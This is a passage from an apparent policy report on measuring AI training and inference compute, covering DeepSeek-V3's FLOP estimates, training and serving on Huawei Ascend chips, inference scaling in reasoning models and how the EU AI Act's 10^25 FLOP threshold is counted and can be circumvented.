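These choices were not all responses to the export version of the chip. DeepSeek had already used a mixture of experts in its previous model, V2, and the coarse 8-bit addition affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the unrestricted H100. The limit of four servers and the decision not to split individual matrix multiplications across GPUs during training are more closely tied to the H800's slow links.

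DeepSeek also rejected a number format because the H800 could not handle it efficiently, a small example of the hardware lottery. The team had designed the format, which is logarithmic, for sending data between chips. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, it gave better training accuracy than the two standard 8-bit formats. But the H800 lacks circuits for fast conversion into and out of the format, and the conversion would have added 50–100% to the communication work. The developers had measured the merits of the idea separately from the extra work it required on the chip, which is not possible for Hooker's historical examples.

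Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers for more precise 8-bit addition, conversion circuits and separate processors for communication. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can apply scaling factors to small groups of numbers directly. Nvidia had announced that feature by the time V3 came out, so DeepSeek's paper did not lead to it, but the feature still supports the general point that chip design follows research.

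### Work done and capacity rented

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to compare the two standard estimates of training compute. The estimate from the model uses the 37 billion active parameters and the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate from the hardware starts with 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Zhao and colleagues report that each GPU delivered 432 trillion FLOP/s, which was 43.73% of its rated 16-bit speed. The rated speed is therefore about 988 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers. Multiplying the GPU-seconds by these rated speeds gives the maximum number of operations the rented chips could have done at each precision.

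| What the figure measures | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Work, from 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Work, from the team's 250 billion FLOP per token | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% |
| Work, from the team's measured 432 trillion FLOP/s | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% |
| Capacity at the rated 16-bit speed | 9.5 × 10^24 | 95% |
| Capacity at the rated 8-bit speed | 1.9 × 10^25 | 190% |

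Training DeepSeek-V3 took well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rented GPUs' total capacity was just under the threshold at their 16-bit rated speed and almost twice the threshold at their 8-bit rated speed. An official who knew only the GPU-hours and used the 8-bit speed from Nvidia's specifications would therefore wrongly place V3 above the threshold.

The three figures for work differ because they count different operations. The simple formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which the other two include. A language model predicts each token from earlier ones only, so it needs just half of the table of attention scores. The 3.7 × 10^24 figure counts only that half, while the 4.1 × 10^24 figure counts the whole table. All three leave out the recalculation of intermediate results, which DeepSeek did to save memory.

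Correcting the hardware estimate for utilisation brings it into line with the three figures for work if the 16-bit rating is used. At the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI gives as typical, that rating yields 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that contains all three figures. The 8-bit rating yields 5.7–9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too high even at the low end. Neither rating describes the whole run exactly, because V3 mixed the two precisions.

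A mistake about the model can distort the estimate just as much. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula instead of the active 37 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. The published GPU-hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs, so none of these figures includes all the compute used to develop V3.

If DeepSeek had followed the same recipe on H100s with full-speed links, the first row of the table would be identical. But better links might have led it to change the recipe, which has a large effect on the FLOP count. A dense model built like Llama 3.1 405B uses 2,448 billion FLOP per token, so training it on the same amount of text would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Zhao and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts models comparable to such models or better. A developer that could not overlap the traffic between experts with computation might reasonably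 choose the simpler dense design, and would exceed the EU's threshold with a model no more capable than V3.

### Training on Huawei's Ascend

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to leave Nvidia's hardware altogether. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarizes a Financial Times report on the attempt. After the success of R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model, Chinese regulators encouraged the company to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for R2, the planned successor, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), analysts faulted the chips for poor stability, slower links than Nvidia's and less mature software. The same engineers had more success running models on Ascend than training them.

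The account of the failed run comes from unnamed sources, but the weaknesses they describe are in areas V3 relied on. V3's design depends on moving tokens between chips, and its code was written for Nvidia's circuits and network, so it is hard to move to other hardware. Meanwhile, DeepSeek began fitting its models to Chinese hardware in advance. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the company had optimized the format of V3.1 for domestic chips that had not yet been released.

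The best technical evidence on training comes from a different team, at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. Its report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. With the openly available recipe, the chips achieved 11.67% utilisation. After the team reorganised how the work was split among chips and rewrote key routines, utilisation rose to 34.22%, so the same work took about a third of the time.

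Two problems account for much of the original inefficiency. The first is communication, which took up 52% of the time the team recorded on the chips. The second is sparse attention, in which V4-Pro compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the chip has to gather data from scattered places in memory, so the time does not fall in proportion, as was also true of the early approximations of attention. Sparse attention took about a quarter of the calculation time, more than the main matrix multiplications combined, while the circuits assigned to it were mostly idle.

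The rise in utilisation also shows how much a hardware-based estimate depends on software. An official who assumed 30–50% utilisation for the untuned system would have overstated the work done by a factor of 2.6 to 4.3.

The Huawei-led team started from DeepSeek's finished weights and specialized them for operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the cluster had about 1,000 chips, half the number DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, nevertheless judged that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training, which is more complex.

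### Running DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Inference on Ascend has reached commercial scale. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that V4.1 Flash, one of DeepSeek's newer models, was handling substantial live traffic on the Ascend 950. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek's inference program, DeepInfer, also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

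Caching shortens the wait considerably by letting the system reuse calculations for text it has already processed. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that 97.2% of input was served from the cache. An average request therefore needed new calculations for fewer than 3,000 of its input tokens. The figures show that Ascend can support a busy service, but they don't compare its speed with Nvidia's on the same requests.

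Moving the model took a lot of engineering. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the Ascend versions of core software that DeepSeek released on September 30. They include DeepGEMM, which performs the 8-bit matrix multiplications, and DeepEP, which sends tokens to their experts. DeepSeek had earlier fitted these routines closely to the H800. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, told Science and Technology Daily that simply porting code from one chip to another would not bring out the new chip's performance.

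Developers outside DeepSeek face similar work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examines the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular inference program. This version uses separate code to replace substantial parts of the original, and it supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, depending on the release. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the model on four older AMD accelerators. To make it run well, engineers had to restore correct output as well as improve speed. They then reached 1,327 tokens per second across 64 simultaneous requests.

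### Why inference moves more easily

The evidence suggests that inference is easier to move between chips than training. The comparison between 2025 and late 2026 is weak evidence by itself, because Huawei had released a new generation of chips and DeepSeek had rewritten its software in the meantime. The reports from 2025 are stronger evidence, because Huawei's engineers got inference to work better than training when both had to use the same hardware.

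The difference has good technical reasons. Inference needs only the forward pass, while training adds the backward pass and requires the chips to hold intermediate results and several extra numbers for each weight. Zhong also points out that the weights are relatively fixed during inference, so engineers can optimize the program around them.

An operator can also spread a finished model over a convenient number of chips. When DeepSeek served V3 on H800s, it processed prompts on groups of 32 GPUs, with nine of the specialized experts on each GPU, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes. To write answers, it used the same weights in a different arrangement, with some experts duplicated and only two on each GPU.

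Pretraining uses thousands of connected chips for weeks. Zhao and colleagues warn that the risk of a breakdown grows with the size of the cluster, and that a crash can force an expensive restart. They also warn of calculation errors that the hardware fails to detect, which can spread through a long run and damage the model. On an inference server, such an error may spoil some answers, but it doesn't change the stored weights.

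Because of this difference, a company with a limited supply of Nvidia chips has reason to keep them for training and run inference on other hardware. Zhong expects that moving inference to Chinese hardware would free some high-end chips for developing the next generation of models. Knowing what hardware runs a model for the public could then be little help in working out what hardware was used to train it.

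DeepSeek reportedly plans to move training to Huawei chips as well, with the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its next generation of models (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives the size of a data centre the company is building with a version of that chip. A full pretraining run there would be a much harder test than the work on V4-Pro, which started from weights DeepSeek had already trained.

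## Reasoning models, whose ability depends on computing power at use

The make of chip a finished model runs on usually has little effect on its average ability, but the amount of compute it uses for each answer can have a large effect. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on competition mathematics. One showed the score rising with the compute used for extra training, and the other showed it rising with the compute used on each question, while the weights stayed the same.

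### Ways to spend more on an answer

A model uses roughly 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP and a 100,000-token answer takes about 7 × 10^15. Reasoning models use most of those tokens for intermediate steps. A model does a limited amount of arithmetic per token, so a problem with many steps needs many tokens. Writing the steps out also lets the model correct them later. Developers train models to do this mainly through reinforcement learning. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), this extra training can improve performance significantly with very little compute, in which case it barely changes a count of training operations.

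An operator can also let the model try several times and keep the best answer. Suppose the model solves a problem on one try in five (p = 0.2) and a program can tell for certain whether an answer is right. If the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on one try has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, 89% in ten and 99% in twenty. The average score on a test with many problems rises more slowly, because some problems are beyond the model. If the model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and the other half never, its average on one try is also 20%, but ten tries raise it only to about 50%.

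The gain also depends on the checker. Someone who picks one of the ten answers at random is back at 20%. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. According to slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, this method raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gain levelled off before 100 samples. Voting makes results worse when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer turns up 20% of the time and one wrong answer 30%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 2024 study by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing as the number of samples increased by a factor of 10,000. Without an automatic checker,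 the common ways of choosing among the samples stopped improving after several hundred.

Teams of agents combine longer work with more attempts. One copy of a model divides a job, other copies do the parts or check them, and a surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, keeps notes and runs tools. According to the Stanford slides, o1 ran for seconds and o3 for minutes, while current scaffolds can run for days or weeks.

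### OpenAI's o3 in December 2024

An early demonstration came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for a preview of o3 on 100 private puzzles at two levels of computing power.

| Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle | Score |
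|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens in both set-ups, so the larger budget went to more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 170 times as much compute roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong. A person would have solved a puzzle for about $5.

The weights still mattered a great deal. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%, and ARC Prize commented, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles.

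### Tests that vary the budget

Two points on one benchmark are weak evidence about other kinds of work. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran broader tests, reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. The models could submit as many answers as they liked, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

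| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

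The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro look small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets on these tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on both when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because a model can't test medical advice as it can test a program.

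Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it did not. Even the 9.3-point gain is overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best answer, which a user without an answer key could not have picked out. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

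AI models do much better at hacking tasks with larger token budgets, and success is easy to check because an attack either works or fails. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI later estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and that with 50 million tokens it had the same success rate on tasks that take about 4 hours.

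The harness, the program around a model, can matter more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results on a set of unfamiliar games that the player has to work out by playing. With a standard harness that carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The whole test cost about $38,000 at low effort and $26,000 at maximum effort. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, for $17,000–23,000. What a set of weights can do therefore depends on the harness as well as the computing budget.

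### Ord's argument against relying on training compute

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, drew the consequence for regulation. Earlier research had suggested that ten times more inference often improves results as much as three to ten times more pretraining. From this he took a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude:

effective training = actual pretraining + 0.7 × extra inference

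Under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would perform almost like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if its inference compute were multiplied by 10,000. The exponent would rise from 24 to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord expected people to do this first for a small number of important tasks, where they could afford a very large multiple.

He said the main limit was that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help, and that raising the plateau takes research. But he thought developers were raising it quickly, and pointed out that o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

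Ord also explained why lawmakers could not simply add inference to the count. Training thresholds identify dangerous models, but a threshold that included inference would have to identify dangerous uses of them. The same weights would fall above or below the threshold depending on how much computing power each user ran them with.

### Better models and more chips

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument on published benchmark scores during a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that advocates compute limits. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of inference tokens. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla describes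 the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Both figures are within the range Ord used.

The disagreement is therefore about how much training compute inference can replace. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores for models from every half-year levelled off as tokens increased. If each model has a ceiling, extra inference may make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute but not a thousandfold one. On most of the benchmarks, however, newer models kept improving up to larger token budgets.

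These comparisons mix models of different ages from different developers. A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, but they differ in their training methods as well as in their training compute.

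This evidence supports using training compute to find the most capable models. It is less reassuring about a model below the threshold that can do one specific dangerous thing at an affordable budget, which is no less dangerous because a larger model could do the same thing with fewer tokens. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of his argument from October, Ord (2025) no longer expects inference to break the system of thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still need a great deal of training. But he wants regulators to take inference into account when they assess a model's risk.

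The number of chips limits heavy use more than occasional use. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A company that wants to replace thousands of workers with such a model needs a lot of hardware, but someone with a single task does not. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 50 million tokens take about 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP by the simple formula, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train it. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. In his revised version, Ord applies the point to stolen weights, noting that a thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon has only a few tasks to run.

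Inference, unlike most pretraining, does not need one large site, so it is harder to find by watching the biggest data centres. It is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000.

### What existing rules leave out

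*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveys possible controls on inference. It compares how three training-compute regimes treat inference: the EU AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. Ansari classes all three as "silent" and concludes that none attaches a duty to inference.

That is a small sample, and it leaves out an EU document that does mention inference. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet the Act's requirements, those developers should account for inference compute, as Ord notes. But the rules on which models the law covers do not mention inference. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the EU's threshold however many tokens its users use on a task, and would come under the stricter duties only if the EU's AI Office designated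 it on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

### A rule about weights and a budget

METR treats ability as a curve that gives a model's score at each level of spending. A regulator could use such a curve to limit the score a model may reach on a fixed budget, or to find the least spending needed to reach a dangerous level of performance. In the second case, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If each attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, a working attack costs $50 on average, provided the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

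Either rule would have to specify more than the model's weights and a compute figure. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report how many answers a model may submit, what feedback it gets, and whether the budget goes into one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the same number of tokens among ten runs raised the score from 42% to 61%, if a question counts as solved when at least one of the ten answers is right. The GPT-6 Astra results show that either rule would also have to specify the harness.

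The unit of the budget also matters. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from a large model takes more arithmetic than one from a small model. Dollars allow comparisons between models and with human labour, but falling prices would make a limit set in dollars stricter every year. Counting operations avoids both problems but requires knowing the model's active size.

Testers also have to decide how large the budget should be. AISI has capped some of its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens because the models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. The cap is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a safety rule needs a budget closer to what a determined attacker would spend. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model has stopped solving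 harder tasks as its budget grows.

Ord suggests a simpler amendment that needs no figure for inference compute. The law could keep the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also cover models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from long inference. He concedes that this would blur a clear line. Since developers now routinely train models to reason at length, it might also effectively lower the threshold for nearly everyone.

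### Who would know the budget

A company that serves its own model counts every token because it bills by the token. Cloud providers could also keep records for a regulator, as some researchers have proposed for training. Ansari points out that inference is harder to track than training because it consists of many small requests, often from other programs, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy. A customer could also split one large job among many accounts.

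Once people download an open-weight model, its developer can't see how they use it. If they rent chips, the cloud provider knows how many and for how long, but not necessarily which model they ran or how many attempts it made at a task. If they own the chips, they can run the model without anyone else knowing. Working commercial technology exists for most of the twenty controls that Ansari reviews, but the ratings are based on evidence from commercial providers, and he finds none of the controls adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

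The developer of an open model would have to test it before release, when a regulator cannot yet see how much inference people will use. The test would need an inference budget that accounts for all future users, including those who will run the model with better harnesses on cheaper chips.

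## The EU AI Act: counting the operations used in training

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts general-purpose models by the number of operations used to train them, regardless of which chips were used. The European Commission has since explained in detail how developers should count these operations. The Commission's rules are the most complete attempt so far to describe a model in law without referring to its hardware.

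### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because these capabilities are hard to judge in advance, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider of a model classified this way, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

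Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, counted from the day the model meets the condition or the day the provider learns that it will. In practice, the provider learns this before the model meets the condition. Companies reserve chips well before they use them, so in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission tells providers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total, since later fine-tuning could push it over. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

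A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Evidence can include benchmark results or forecasts that place the model behind the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to contain. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The standard for "high-impact" rises as leading models improve, so a provider whose model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2024.

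The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary laws it adopts under powers granted by the main law. A better algorithm lets a developer get more capability from each operation. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper, so more developers can reach 10^25 operations, but a model trained with that many is no more capable than before.

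### What goes into the total

The Act's preamble includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the cumulative total. More generally, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 15 trillion tokens, then uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of new text and keeps the best trillion for fine-tuning.

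| Work | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic text | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded text |
| Fine-tuning on the best trillion tokens | 0.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Trying out new training methods on other models | 1.0 × 10^24 | No |
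| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |

The official total of 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but everything in the table adds up to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

The compute used to generate discarded text counts because the developer had to generate all of the text to find the best tenth. Failed experiments do not count if they contributed only what the researchers learned from them. By the same logic, an abandoned pretraining run should not count if the developer discarded the weights, although the Commission does not give that example. Safety tests are also exempt, so a developer is not penalized for testing more.

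Developers could exploit some of the exceptions. Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, since nobody could tell that data from other public text. In the example, publishing the synthetic text would reduce the total to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, creates a bigger gap because the Commission leaves out the large model's own training. For example, a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that uses 400 billion parameters for each token would need 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training data. If the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, its total, including the data generation, is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. The exemption prevents a tiny phone model from being classed as a systemic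 risk just because it learned from a large one. But a student can inherit much of its teacher's ability, in which case its count understates what it can do.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) foresaw this kind of problem in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They warn that each definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count.

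The Commission limits such avoidance by reading the word "model" broadly. In principle, everything a provider later develops from a large pretraining run counts as the same model. A provider that makes an 8-bit copy of its own systemic-risk model therefore has the same duties for the copy as for the original. It is less clear whether those duties extend to a distilled student model that had its own pretraining run.

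### Two methods and a 30% margin

Providers may estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's design, using the two formulas described earlier. The Commission requires the estimate to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30%. This is much tighter than Epoch AI's factor of three for outside estimates, reasonably so, since a developer has its own records. Even within that margin, a provider that reports 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could belong to a model on either side of the threshold.

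The hardware formula's result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. To justify this threshold, it estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models, two of them from chip-hours with an assumed utilisation of 50%. One of those two, an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100s, was estimated at about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, which Epoch AI also considers typical, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

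The design formula has a different weakness, which is that the Commission misstates when its shortcut is safe. The guidelines allow 6 × parameters × tokens for some large dense models, and rightly exclude mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. In the analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, the work of comparing tokens with one another is negligible when the width of the model's layers is much larger than a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. A footnote in the guidelines replaces the width with the number of parameters. For texts of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth of the length is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that, so all of them meet the footnote's condition. Yet at that length the comparisons can more than double the operation count, as in the earlier example. If a developer trained mainly on long texts and relied on the footnote, its estimate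 could fall far outside the 30% margin.

The Commission requires providers to report only one estimate, but Erben and colleagues recommend reporting both, since a large gap between them would reveal a mistake or a false statement.

### What is an operation?

Article 3 defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes each of these numbers as an integer of fixed precision multiplied by a power of a fixed base. For example, a computer can store 1.25 as 5 × 2^−2.

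The definition sets no minimum precision, and the Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". An 8-bit multiplication therefore counts as much as a 32-bit one, as in Epoch AI's estimates. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training may finish in half the time, but its operation count stays the same. In the hardware formula, utilisation has to be measured against the same rated speed that the formula uses. For DeepSeek-V3, utilisation is 44% with the H800's 16-bit rating or 22% with its 8-bit rating, and both give the same total.

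Counting operations equally at every precision is fair as long as low precision does little harm to training, as DeepSeek found with 8 bits on its smaller models. If 4-bit training turned out to need more operations for the same quality, a developer using 4-bit chips would reach the threshold with a weaker model. Weighting each operation by its number of bits would correct for this accurately only by coincidence, since nothing suggests that a model's ability falls in proportion to the number of bits used in training.

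Integer operations are harder to fit into the EU definition. AI chips often have circuits for 8-bit integers, which are whole numbers without an exponent. On a literal reading of the definition, a developer that did its matrix multiplications in integers could leave most of its arithmetic out of the count. This argument would be weaker if the developer scaled its integers in groups, as low-precision methods commonly do. If the scaling factor is a power of two, each value is an integer times a power of a fixed base, as Article 3 describes. The Commission's instruction refers to "all operations", which also suggests that integer operations count, but it mentions only floating-point precision. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 counted "integer or floating-point operations", and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same words. This wording avoids the problem for digital chips,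 but the problem arises again with analog hardware.

The word "assignment" has no effect in practice, because neither of the Commission's formulas counts assignments, but it would cause more trouble if anyone applied it. In programming, an assignment stores a value. If every store counted as an operation, the total would depend on how often a program wrote to memory, and two programs that compute the same function could have very different totals. FlashAttention, for instance, moves about a ninth as much data as ordinary attention.

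The Commission leaves recalculated results out of the count, so the total does not depend on how much memory the chips have. In the extreme case, a chip that is short of memory repeats the whole forward pass and executes 8 operations per weight and token instead of 6. If the repeated operations counted, a run designed to take 9 × 10^24 FLOP would total 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer would cross the threshold only because its chips were short of memory. Providers that use the hardware formula have to take care, because a utilisation figure taken from the chips' own counters includes the repeated operations.

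Under these rules, the same training recipe gives nearly the same total on any digital accelerator. But the rules cannot correct for a chip's influence on the recipe. If slow links between chips lead a developer to choose a dense model over a mixture of experts, the operation count can rise tenfold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticizes the thresholds for departing from the technological neutrality of the Act's original framework. The count is nearly neutral between chips, but it favours methods that use less arithmetic.

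### When someone else modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

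The Commission made the threshold relative because adding a given amount of text takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and the evidence on reasoning models suggests that the threshold is high. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on training after pretraining, mainly to improve its reasoning. That is a quarter of the compute used for pretraining, so another company doing this work on DeepSeek's base model would have turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model without becoming its provider.

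The rule could also leave a gap when combined with the cumulative threshold. If a model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that adds 3 × 10^24 passes the one-third mark and becomes the provider. Because the guidelines count the training of any existing weights, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the company has to notify the Commission. A company that adds 2.5 × 10^24 also ends up above 10^25, but it is below the one-third mark and does not become the provider. The original developer is not responsible for work that others did independently. A model could therefore exceed the threshold without anyone having to report it, unless the Commission looked beyond the one-third test, which is only indicative, to the actual change in ability.

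### The position in December 2026

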